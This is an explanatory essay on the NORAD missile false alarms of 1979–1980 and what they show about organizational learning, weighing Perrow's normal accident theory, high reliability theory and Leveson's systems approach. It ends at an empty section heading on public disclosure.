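# Organizational learning from nuclear false alarms and the normal-accidents critique

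## The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, US military command posts received four false alarms from the computers of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assessed missile warning data in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. A false alarm is any warning of attack when no attack is under way, whatever the cause. The displays showed hundreds and sometimes thousands of Soviet missiles. Fighters took off once, and on two other occasions the crews of nuclear bombers started their engines. Each time, officers concluded that the data were false, and the forces stood down.

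NORAD then repaired the faults, but Scott Sagan of Stanford University doubted that this had made the military safer. His doubt concerned organizational learning, a lasting change in what an organization does as a result of experience. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on the alarms, Sagan treated them as "normal accidents" and found defense officials reluctant to learn from mistakes. The phrase comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who claimed that a system will have serious accidents, however well people run it, if its parts affect each other in unforeseen ways and its steps follow too fast for anyone to stop a failure from spreading. The alarms have since entered the debate about artificial intelligence. In November 2023 the research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reconstructed the June 1980 events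 to examine how much protection a human in the loop gives.

### The warning system

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described a system of sensors, computers with their communication lines, and command posts.

The sensors worked on two physical principles. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile itself, so an officer with an ambiguous satellite reading could wait for independent evidence from radar. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would be the first radars to detect intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. PAVE PAWS radars covered submarine-launched missiles off the east and west coasts, two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico,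 and a radar system called PARCS detected intercontinental missiles in the last phase of flight. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine-launched missile could arrive sooner and might destroy many of the radars and command posts on which the warning depended.

Four command posts received the results: NORAD; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and an alternate to the NMCC at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and PAVE PAWS fed all four directly. All the other sensors, including BMEWS, fed only NORAD, which analyzed their data and sent the results to the other three. NORAD also sent them its own analysis of any submarine attack. A duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon could therefore compare two separate computations of a submarine attack, but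 relied on NORAD alone for what the BMEWS radars had detected.

When a warning appeared, the command posts discussed it in a formal conference call. Hart and Goldwater listed three levels of these calls. The first, the Missile Display Conference, connected the duty officers. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 of them for routine reasons and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, the next level was a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in more senior people and began measures to protect the forces, such as readying airborne command posts. The third level, which nobody had ever convened, was a Missile Attack Conference that would have brought in the president.

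SAC also followed its own procedure without waiting for any conference. In the 1950s and 1960s it had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, but by 1980 the bombers stood on the ground. In *False Missile Alerts*, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter that SAC had to raise their readiness on any missile warning, however unlikely it looked, because bombers caught on the runway would be lost (Brown, 1980).

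Hart and Goldwater counted four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980, and two of them had nothing to do with NORAD's computers. The first came on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that it was "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, with four or five minutes left before the predicted impact off the Oregon coast. The other conference came in March 1980, after the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected path of one included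 Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Odom's October memo also shows that practice departed from the three-level scheme. The Pentagon duty officer should "technically" have started another call, code-named NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater gave the chairman as an example of the senior people whom a Threat Assessment Conference would bring in, but if Odom had the rules right, such a conference was running that night without the chairman.

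A computer fault had also led to a call at this level before November 1979. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski about a Threat Assessment Conference on 21 June 1978 that lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in the PARCS system. An attack had looked very unlikely from the start because PARCS came so late in the warning sequence.

### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a test on NORAD's 427M computer system appeared on the live warning displays. The computers automatically sent it to the other command posts, as they were designed to do with a real warning. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the account that Brown wrote for Carter afterwards. Brown wrote that NORAD staff could not tell at first glance that the attack was false, and that they began the procedures for a mass raid while the Pentagon convened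 a Threat Assessment Conference.

The direct lines from the sensors showed that the data were false. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced, and inconsistencies emerged at NORAD in about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had registered no launches, though both were working normally. According to Brown, the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes.

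By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off from Andrews Air Force Base, without the president or the secretary of defense aboard.

Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews were put on heightened alert and bomber crews were sent to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and with access to every record, which gives his account considerable weight. But he was also trying hard to reassure, and the following June he described a rule under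 which SAC raised its bombers' readiness on any missile warning. That rule is hard to reconcile with what he told Carter, and one of the two statements needs a qualification he did not supply.

The timing is also in doubt. According to the headlines of a 2020 National Security Archive posting, 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an "attack was underway". By Brown's account, the conference had already dismissed the warning by then. Brown's first readers were also dissatisfied with his memo, and their marginal comments are recorded in the source notes of *National Security Policy*, a volume of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Carter told Brown that the event "should have been reported to me immediately". David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the memo an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out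 what had happened.

### 28 May and 3 June 1980

The next false alarm, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same moment the display at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. Brown described it to Carter in *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo of 7 June. Nobody convened a conference or alerted any forces, but NORAD opened a technical investigation. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper written that July, called it a small version of what followed.

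The false alarm began in the early hours of 3 June 1980. Investigators later concluded that a failing chip had put stray 2s in place of zeros in the filler message that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to test the lines. Hart and Goldwater put the first false count at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, while the NORAD paper gives 0525, which does not match even if it means Greenwich time (1:25 a.m. in Washington). The sources agree much better on the intervals between events, so the table below gives times in minutes from the first false count at SAC.

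| Minute | Event | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | The NMCC display shows missiles classed as no threat, then clears within seconds | Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces |
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States; the count soon jumps to 200 | Department of Defense |
| 2 | SAC sounds its klaxon; bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start engines | Budura |
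| 3 | NORAD reports all clear | Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces |
| About 4 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard | Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles, labeled as BMEWS data | Department of Defense |
| 12 | The NMCC display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles | Department of Defense |
| 14 | The NMCC convenes a Missile Display Conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have already landed | Budura; Department of Defense |
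| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false | Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces |
| 24 | The NMCC raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference | Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off | Budura |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack | Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces |
| 32 | The NMCC ends the Threat Assessment Conference | Department of Defense |
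| 33 | SAC ends its alert and the crews go back to barracks | Hart and Goldwater |

According to a 4 June fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed to Brown, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post taxied into position for takeoff at Andrews. By the time it got there, the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's consoles, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. The Pacific aircraft did take off and, according to the National Security Archive, stayed up for several hours.

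Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that they had disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were getting different numbers from one another. Brown added that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's counts, so duty officers could see the contradiction from the beginning. NORAD's own screens stayed clear throughout because they received data by a different route from the other posts. This helped NORAD to be sure that there was no attack, but it also meant that the people in Cheyenne Mountain could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

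It is harder to judge how firmly officers disbelieved the displays. Brown told Carter that the appropriate people had recognized the false indication within two or three minutes, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that all the command posts did so "within minutes". Yet SAC did not end its alert until 33 minutes after the first false count, and the Pentagon raised the level of the conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. Hart and Goldwater explained the step as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces considered that explanation far too generous and asked why nobody could have ended the matter sooner, without a call that automatically sends aircraft up. Brown's memo also suggests some doubt, because it says the Pentagon asked NORAD for an assessment when the duty officer raised the level, which would hardly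 have been necessary if the officer already had one and trusted it.

The senators noticed "an air of confusion" after controllers at the posts had decided that the data were erroneous. They did not doubt that the controllers could recognize bad data, but asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that came just after a burst of bad data, while everyone was still looking for the fault.

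### 6 June 1980

To find the fault, NORAD restored its computers to their 3 June configuration and waited for the error to recur, which it did on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. Engineers had changed the program after 3 June to catch a repeat, but the change did not catch this one in time.

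Pentagon staff reacted faster than they had three days earlier. The NMCC convened a Missile Display Conference two minutes after the first false count, NORAD immediately declared no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended two minutes later. As on 3 June, SAC sounded the klaxon and crews started their engines. SAC's alert did not end until 17 minutes after the first false count, 13 minutes after the conference had closed. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes this wait as hard to justify, since everybody knew by then that the system was generating errors. According to the NORAD paper, the false counts continued for another ten minutes after the conference, which partly defends SAC's delay, although no other command post believed the counts.

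Official totals differ because sources disagree about whether the 6 June alarm reached the level of a Threat Assessment Conference. Hart and Goldwater count four such conferences, on 3 October, 9 November, 15 March and 3 June. In 1981 the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, reported five, including one on 6 June. The senators are almost certainly right. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written on 6 June, puts the event below that level, and neither Brown's memo nor the NORAD paper lists anything above a Missile Display Conference.

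### Brzezinski's phone call

The best-known story about these alarms is also one of the least well established. Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, retold it in his memoirs after hearing it from Brzezinski. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. When the National Security Archive published the passage in 2012, it dated the calls to 9 November 1979, and most retellings have used that date.

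Odom's notes make the date of 9 November 1979 doubtful. The National Security Archive's 2020 posting quotes him on the conference of 3 June 1980, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". The 3 June alarm came in the middle of the night, and its counts, around 200 and then 2,020, are close to those Gates remembered. The 9 November alarm was dismissed in less than six minutes, if Brown's timing is right, which leaves little room for three phone calls with pauses between them. Odom was certainly woken once in those months, on 3 October 1979, as the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) revealed. That alarm concerned a single missile, and the duty officer decided against the call that would have included Brzezinski.

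A June date for the call does not fit perfectly. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which is a garbled version of the November cause, and NORAD had already called the data false by the time the Pentagon convened the senior conference on 3 June. Perhaps Brzezinski or Gates combined the events of two nights. The call may well have happened, but it is poor evidence for what officials believed on 9 November.

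Brown's confidence fell over these seven months. In November he assured Carter that a new ban on connecting the test computer without notice had made a repeat impossible, and that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. On 7 June, after three more false alarms from a different fault, he wrote that they "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", though he still trusted the people who read the displays. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter that the Pentagon was disturbed enough to order a review going well beyond the latest failure. Over the following months, NORAD changed its equipment, messages and procedures. Did those repairs make missile warning safer, or did they leave the sources of failure in place?

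## Two theories of whether dangerous organizations can learn to be safe

In the 1980s and 1990s, social scientists argued about the more general question of whether an organization that runs dangerous technology can learn enough from its failures to avoid a catastrophe. Perrow believed that some technologies make this impossible. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who worked together at Berkeley, had studied organizations that seemed to manage it every day. Sagan then used the history of US nuclear forces, including NORAD, to test the two views against each other.

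### Normal accident theory

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, he traced the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but the four interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half of the core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

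Perrow (1999) generalized from this case in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984. He used the term "interactive complexity" for the unforeseen effects of a system's parts on each other, and "tight coupling" for steps that follow so fast or so rigidly that there is little slack to stop a failure. By calling accidents in systems with both properties "normal", he meant that they were inevitable, not that they were frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

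An assembly line is the opposite of a complex system, because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so problems can spread between them. Perrow stressed that most interactions in every system, even the most complex, are simple and visible. The danger comes from the few others, which are either unintended or used so rarely that crews forget about them.

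One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Some charts put the wreck in the wrong position and showed it deeper than it was. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later, trained firefighters opened a door, met a series of explosions and gave up on that part of the ship because they thought it was full of explosive vapor. The explosions had come from three small gas tanks, which had reasonably been stored just inside the door until someone could exchange them for full ones.

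In a loosely coupled system, staff can wait, reorder the steps or improvise a substitute for whatever has broken. In a tightly coupled system they cannot wait, there is only one way to do the job, and the only reliable buffers are those that designers built in beforehand. Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a dean can retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can at least understand why it is failing. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators need time to work out what is happening but do not have it. Perrow wrote that the interactions are often incomprehensible "for some critical period of time" because operators cannot see them, or see them and do not believe them.

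Perrow's chart of industries classed military early warning as both complex and tightly coupled. NORAD's system shows some of his signs of complexity, such as staff who could not see what their own equipment was sending out, and a missile's short flight left little time for delay. But the coupling was looser than the chart implies. In June 1980 the bomber crews started their engines, waited and shut them down again, and officers could have stopped the response at several later points before anyone used a weapon.

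The label "normal accident" also fits some of the false alarms better than others. Perrow reserved the term for unforeseen interactions between several failures, as distinct from the far more common accidents in which a component simply fails, which he thought people could prevent. The alarm of 9 November 1979 fits his definition well, because a test reached the live displays through an unintended connection. The June alarms began with one bad chip, so they fit only if the design of the message that carried the chip's errors was itself a failure. All of the alarms were near misses, meaning that they could have ended in serious harm but did no damage.

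The two properties also require opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling requires centralized control, because events move fast in a fixed order and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But when a system is also complex, only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, so control has to be decentralized. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organization to be both centralized and decentralized. He found that managers of risky systems usually erred toward centralization, and he saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

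Perrow accepted that organizations sometimes learn. He wrote that many industrial processes had probably begun as complex and tightly coupled, and that experience had led engineers to simplify them and add slack. He also described incident reporting in aviation as a form of learning that clearly worked. After a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, investigators discovered that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting program. TWA had no such program. The Federal Aviation Administration had sponsored one in the late 1960s, but pilots and controllers did not support it even though it was supposed to be nonpunitive. The program that succeeded began in 1975. NASA supervised it, and people who reported incidents received immunity in all but extreme cases. By Perrow's account, it received more than 4,000 reports a year.

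Perrow was much less hopeful about what organizations learn from investigating themselves. In *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that investigators tend to blame the operators first, because the remedy is then better training rather than an overhaul of the system. They also blame whatever unusual conditions they find after an accident, without checking how many other plants have had the same conditions and no accident. He also thought that lessons fade, and quoted an engineer who expected no repeat of a serious failure at his chemical plant while everyone remembered it, but feared that as people changed, "time will erode the memory of the catastrophe." Perrow advised redesigning systems that could kill on a large scale, scaling them back sharply or abandoning them. Looking back on the book in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, he wrote that such a system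 perhaps "should not exist".

### High reliability theory

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) accepted that accidents in such systems appear to be normal, but pointed to a small group of organizations that did dangerous, complicated work under time pressure and almost never failed. They were studying three such organizations: the Pacific Gas & Electric Company's electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

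The carriers were the most surprising of these, because they lacked much of what usually makes an organization dependable. Almost the whole crew changed about every forty months. Many sailors were about twenty and inexperienced. No manual described how the entire operation fitted together, and the written rules amounted to a "book of historical errors" that told crews what to avoid. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that the turnover helped. Everyone except the most junior was teaching one job while learning another, so people kept re-examining procedures that a stable crew would have stopped thinking about. Long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. All this took time at sea, and when the Navy saved money by cutting one carrier's preparation by two weeks, the researchers saw the risks to crew and equipment rise.

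They also described a way around Perrow's dilemma about control. A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailors on the deck had the authority and the duty to stop everything if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. Officers might criticize the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, list four conditions that this school of researchers thought would produce reliability:

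- Leaders make both safety and performance priorities, and the whole organization agrees on them. This comes from La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini.
- A "culture of reliability" allows operations to be centralized and decentralized at the same time. The organizational theorist Karl Weick put this forward.
- The organization learns as much as it can from accidents, incidents and near misses, which is another of La Porte and Consolini's conditions.
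- It makes extensive use of redundancy, meaning duplicate parts, channels or people, so that one can fail without the whole failing. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts emphasized this one.

The theory does not require people to be especially rational. Sagan, quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019), described its central belief as the "much more plausible" one that good design and management can compensate for human weakness. To do this, a well-run organization must learn from small failures to prevent large ones. Schulman (2021), a later contributor to the same tradition, wrote that an error in such an organization can prompt further analysis of how to manage uncertainty. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe advised managers to look for weak signals of trouble and not to dismiss unusual events as familiar and harmless. According to the blog post, NASA's managers did the opposite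 with the space shuttle *Columbia*, dismissing a strike by loose foam because earlier flights had survived many debris strikes.

### Sagan's test

According to Purcell (2004), who reviewed *The Limits of Safety* (1993) for a military health journal, Sagan "competitively tests" the two theories against the nuclear forces' conduct in the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system, and the crash of a B-52 at Thule, Greenland. He then used later events, such as the 1973 nuclear alert, to check whether the military had learned from earlier mistakes.

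Nuclear command was a hard test for Perrow's normal accident theory. If any organization met the conditions for high reliability, this one should have. Its leaders knew how bad an accident would be, it had money for duplicate systems, and it could select, isolate and drill its people to a degree no chemical company could match. It had also never started an accidental nuclear war. Evidence of dangerous failures and poor learning there would therefore count more heavily against high reliability theory than the same evidence from a badly run factory.

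Sagan found that evidence in formerly classified archives and concluded that the optimists were wrong. He gave three reasons in an abstract also called *Limits of safety*. Redundant safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, in which supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. Tight coupling means that when one system fails, others quickly follow. And the "parochial interests" of an organization's members limit what it learns from accidents and near misses.

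Sagan's main addition to Perrow's theory was the point about interests. Perrow later said Sagan had shown that the interests of groups within and among the nuclear organizations made training ineffective and often prevented learning, and that the lessons people did draw could be counterproductive. Sagan also gave more weight than Perrow had to the limits of human reasoning in organizations where people, problems and ready-made solutions come together almost at random.

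A lesson can therefore get lost at several points. The people involved may not understand what happened. If they do, they may keep quiet to avoid blame, or their command may describe the event in a way that protects its budget and its independence from other commands. Secrecy then prevents outsiders from correcting the story. According to the library summary of Sagan's *The limits of safety*, "incomprehension, political maneuvering, and even cover-ups" had limited learning from these incidents. Because this claim is about careers and institutions, it could be true or false of a system regardless of how complicated the machinery is.

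The history of nuclear weapon safety devices supports Sagan on the obstacles to learning but also suggests that people can overcome them. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* describes how Stan Spray, Bob Peurifoy and other engineers at Sandia National Laboratories fought what it calls a "parochial organizational tendency to cover up failures". Senior Air Force officers and civilians often opposed the new devices because they feared a loss of readiness. After an explosion at a Titan missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980, the secretary of the Air Force told reporters that he believed the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate". But the engineers eventually persuaded senior Pentagon officials to install their safety systems.

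### What each side would expect after a false alarm

Neither side wrote out predictions for a false alarm at NORAD, but their general claims imply different behavior at each stage of learning.

- Recording: the high reliability researchers would expect duty officers to report every false alarm, including short or embarrassing ones, because nobody will punish them for it. Sagan would expect reports of the alarms that were too visible to hide, and secrecy about the rest.
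- Explaining: on the optimistic view, investigators go beyond the broken part and ask why the design allowed it to matter. Perrow and Sagan would expect them to stop at a faulty component or a careless operator, since that spares the people responsible for the design.
- Repairing: La Porte and his colleagues would look for changes that prevent a whole class of failures, so that false alarms become rarer. Their critics would predict a good fix for the last failure and then another alarm from a different source.
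- Living with the side effects: if the optimists are right, extra checks and backups make the system safer overall. If Perrow and Sagan are right, some of the additions interact with the rest of the system and cause new failures.
- Keeping the lesson: training and culture should preserve it on a well-run command after the people involved have left. Sagan would expect it to fade as staff rotate, and to have trouble crossing into other commands with their own interests.

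Both sides would expect NORAD to replace a failed chip, so the replacement supports neither. A drop in alarms would be better evidence for the optimists, but only if officers kept recording alarms in the same way.

### The exchange of 1994

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange about Sagan's book in 1994. La Porte complained in "A Strawman Speaks Up" that Sagan had attributed to the Berkeley group a more sweeping theory than they held. In a separate reply to Perrow, La Porte and Rochlin argued that the two bodies of research complemented each other more than they competed. Perrow welcomed the book as support for his own position in an article titled "The limits of safety: the enhancement of a theory of accidents" (reprinted as Perrow, 2006). Sagan argued in his own contribution for a political theory of organizational reliability.

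La Porte had a point. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in 1987 about a small group of unusual organizations, called their findings preliminary and admitted that they had seen only part of what happens on a carrier. They did not say that every dangerous organization could do the same. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from this field, adds that the original research covered subunits that may not represent their whole organizations. Flight operations, for example, are only part of what a carrier does.

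The modest version of the theory is easier to defend but much less reassuring. If the researchers were only describing how a few organizations work, their findings give no reason to expect that NORAD would learn well. Sagan's test applies to the stronger claim, that leadership, redundancy and training can make even the most dangerous systems safe. A government can rely on such measures to prevent an accidental war only if that claim is true.

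### Can the evidence refute either theory?

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, raised the more basic problem that near misses cannot settle the argument if both sides can claim every one. A follower of Perrow can read the frightening near misses Sagan collected as proof of how lucky the world has been, while an optimist can read them as proof that the safeguards held every time.

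The absence of an accidental nuclear war does not settle the debate either. If the chance of such a war were 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through forty years without one would be about 67 percent (0.99^40). If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, it would be about 96 percent. Forty years without an accidental nuclear war are therefore less than one and a half times as likely at the lower risk, which makes them only weak evidence that the risk was ten times lower.

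Perrow warned in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If he did, his chart cannot also explain those accidents. Leveson and colleagues add that his rankings match the record badly. Nuclear weapons and airliners are both in the dangerous corner of the chart, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners very rarely crash. Mining and many factories are in the safer parts but have poor safety records. Perrow could answer that he never claimed to predict how often accidents happen and that most mine accidents are not the kind he was explaining. That answer is fair, but it leaves critics very little of the theory to check.

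Hopkins similarly argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to show which accidents belong in that category, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. He also argues that recent attempts to extend the theory with ideas about power and interest groups replace it instead of expanding it. If he is right about this, the nuclear record could confirm all of Sagan's claims about blame and secrecy without confirming any of Perrow's claims about complexity and coupling.

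High reliability theory is just as imprecise. Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any dangerous organization passes this test, because one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They also note that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. Because high reliability researchers picked organizations with good records, they could not tell whether other organizations with the same habits had bad records.

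The critics also deny that the organizations in these studies had the properties Perrow worried about. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors, so a controller's mistake usually leaves time for a correction. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. Dulac and colleagues argue that if these systems are loosely coupled, their safety supports Perrow. They cite La Porte and Consolini's own statement that people in such organizations know "almost everything technical" about their work. This is hard to reconcile with Rochlin and colleagues' claim that no one, on or off the ship, could know every task involved in flight operations. Perhaps crews understood the equipment much better than they understood the organization around it, but then the carrier case falls somewhere between the two theories.

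For missile warning, the most telling criticism concerns a carrier sailor's authority to stop flight operations. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor can only stop them. Waving off a landing almost always puts the aircraft in a safer state, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. A SAC duty officer in June 1980 had no similarly safe choice, so the practice that made carriers safer does not transfer to missile warning. Ignoring the display risked losing the bombers on the ground if the attack was real, and responding to it increased the danger of war if the attack was false.

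In 2003 Jos Rijpma called the debate a dead end in the title of his review of it. That seems too pessimistic, because near misses are more informative if one asks what stopped them. Perrow's distinction between buffers that designers planned and ones that happen to be available helps answer that question. On 3 June 1980 officers compared the missile counts with the sensor readings on the same boards. Designers had planned that safeguard, and it worked, which supports the optimists. The officers also noticed that the numbers followed no sensible sequence, but that was luck, because a fault that produced a plausible attack would have removed the clue.

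### The systems alternative

Leveson and colleagues think both schools confused safety with reliability. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have one without the other. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although no part of it had failed. Its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. The programmers had been told to expect such a signal on landing, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines. A spare leg or a second computer running the same program would not have prevented the crash.

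Their alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An analyst begins with the conditions that must always hold for a system to be safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The analyst then works out who or what enforces each condition, from the equipment up through managers to regulators and legislators. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of what the system is doing and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when the controls are inadequate, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality. The analyst also looks for pressures that weaken the controls over the years.

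For a missile warning system, one such condition would be that command posts display only attacks that a sensor has detected. The chip that failed in June 1980 therefore only partly explains the false alarm. An investigator would also have to explain why nothing stopped the chip's error from reaching SAC's screens as a count of missiles, and why the staff at NORAD had no feedback about what the other posts were seeing. More backups would be only one possible remedy, and Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. They prefer to remove hazards, simplify designs and separate parts that do not need to affect each other. Perrow had also recommended simplifying designs and separating parts, but Leveson and colleagues differ from him mainly in believing that engineers can usually do so at an acceptable cost.

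Leveson and colleagues offer some evidence for this optimism. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which protects submarines against flooding, had not lost a boat to hull failure in 45 years. But they attribute much of that record to unusual conditions: the program has a narrow purpose, and nobody benefits when a submarine floods. In a study of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, they found that trying to speed up development would shorten the schedule by less than 2 percent and make the design much less safe. That result came from a simulation, and most of the evidence that the method is practical comes from its creators.

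The objection that Leveson and her colleagues made to the older theories also applies to STAMP. An analyst can describe any accident afterwards as a failure of control, so it is hard to imagine an accident that would prove the approach wrong. STAMP gives investigators better questions than "which part broke?", but it does not predict whether a military command will ask them when the answers might embarrass its leaders. Sagan's account does predict this, and researchers can test the prediction against the command's own records.

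## How false alarms were recorded and disclosed

NORAD had detailed records of the false alarms that began in its sensors and very few of those that began in its own computers. Hart and Goldwater could publish exact totals of the conference calls that followed satellite and radar detections, but they found that before June 1980 nobody had recorded when a computer or communications line sent out false data. NORAD spokesmen thought such errors might happen two or three times a year.

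The largest computer failures were documented. Odom told Brzezinski about the June 1978 computer mistake in his daily report. After the November 1979 alarm, NORAD convened an Operations Review Board, which spent four months on tests and analysis. NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, compared it to an aircraft accident board in a letter that the National Security Archive later published. The missing records were probably of brief errors that cleared before anyone convened a conference. An organization can learn from such errors at little risk, because they reveal a fault before any military forces have moved in response.

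The gap also affected what the president knew. After Carter visited the Pentagon's command center, Brzezinski told him in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that the warning system had produced seven false alarms since 1960. The later guess of two or three a year would give 36 to 54 over the same eighteen years. The two figures probably count different things. The seven may have been alarms serious enough for NORAD's commander to assess formally, while the later guess covered any stray data and may not apply to the equipment of the 1960s. Carter heard only the lower number, and NORAD had no log from which to correct it.

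Part of the problem was technical. As the June alarms showed, false numbers could appear at SAC or the Pentagon while the screens in Cheyenne Mountain stayed clear, so NORAD could log such an error only if another command reported it. The high reliability researchers emphasized people's willingness to report their own mistakes. That willingness would not have been enough at NORAD, because such an error was visible only to people outside the organization responsible for the equipment.

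### What the public heard in November 1979

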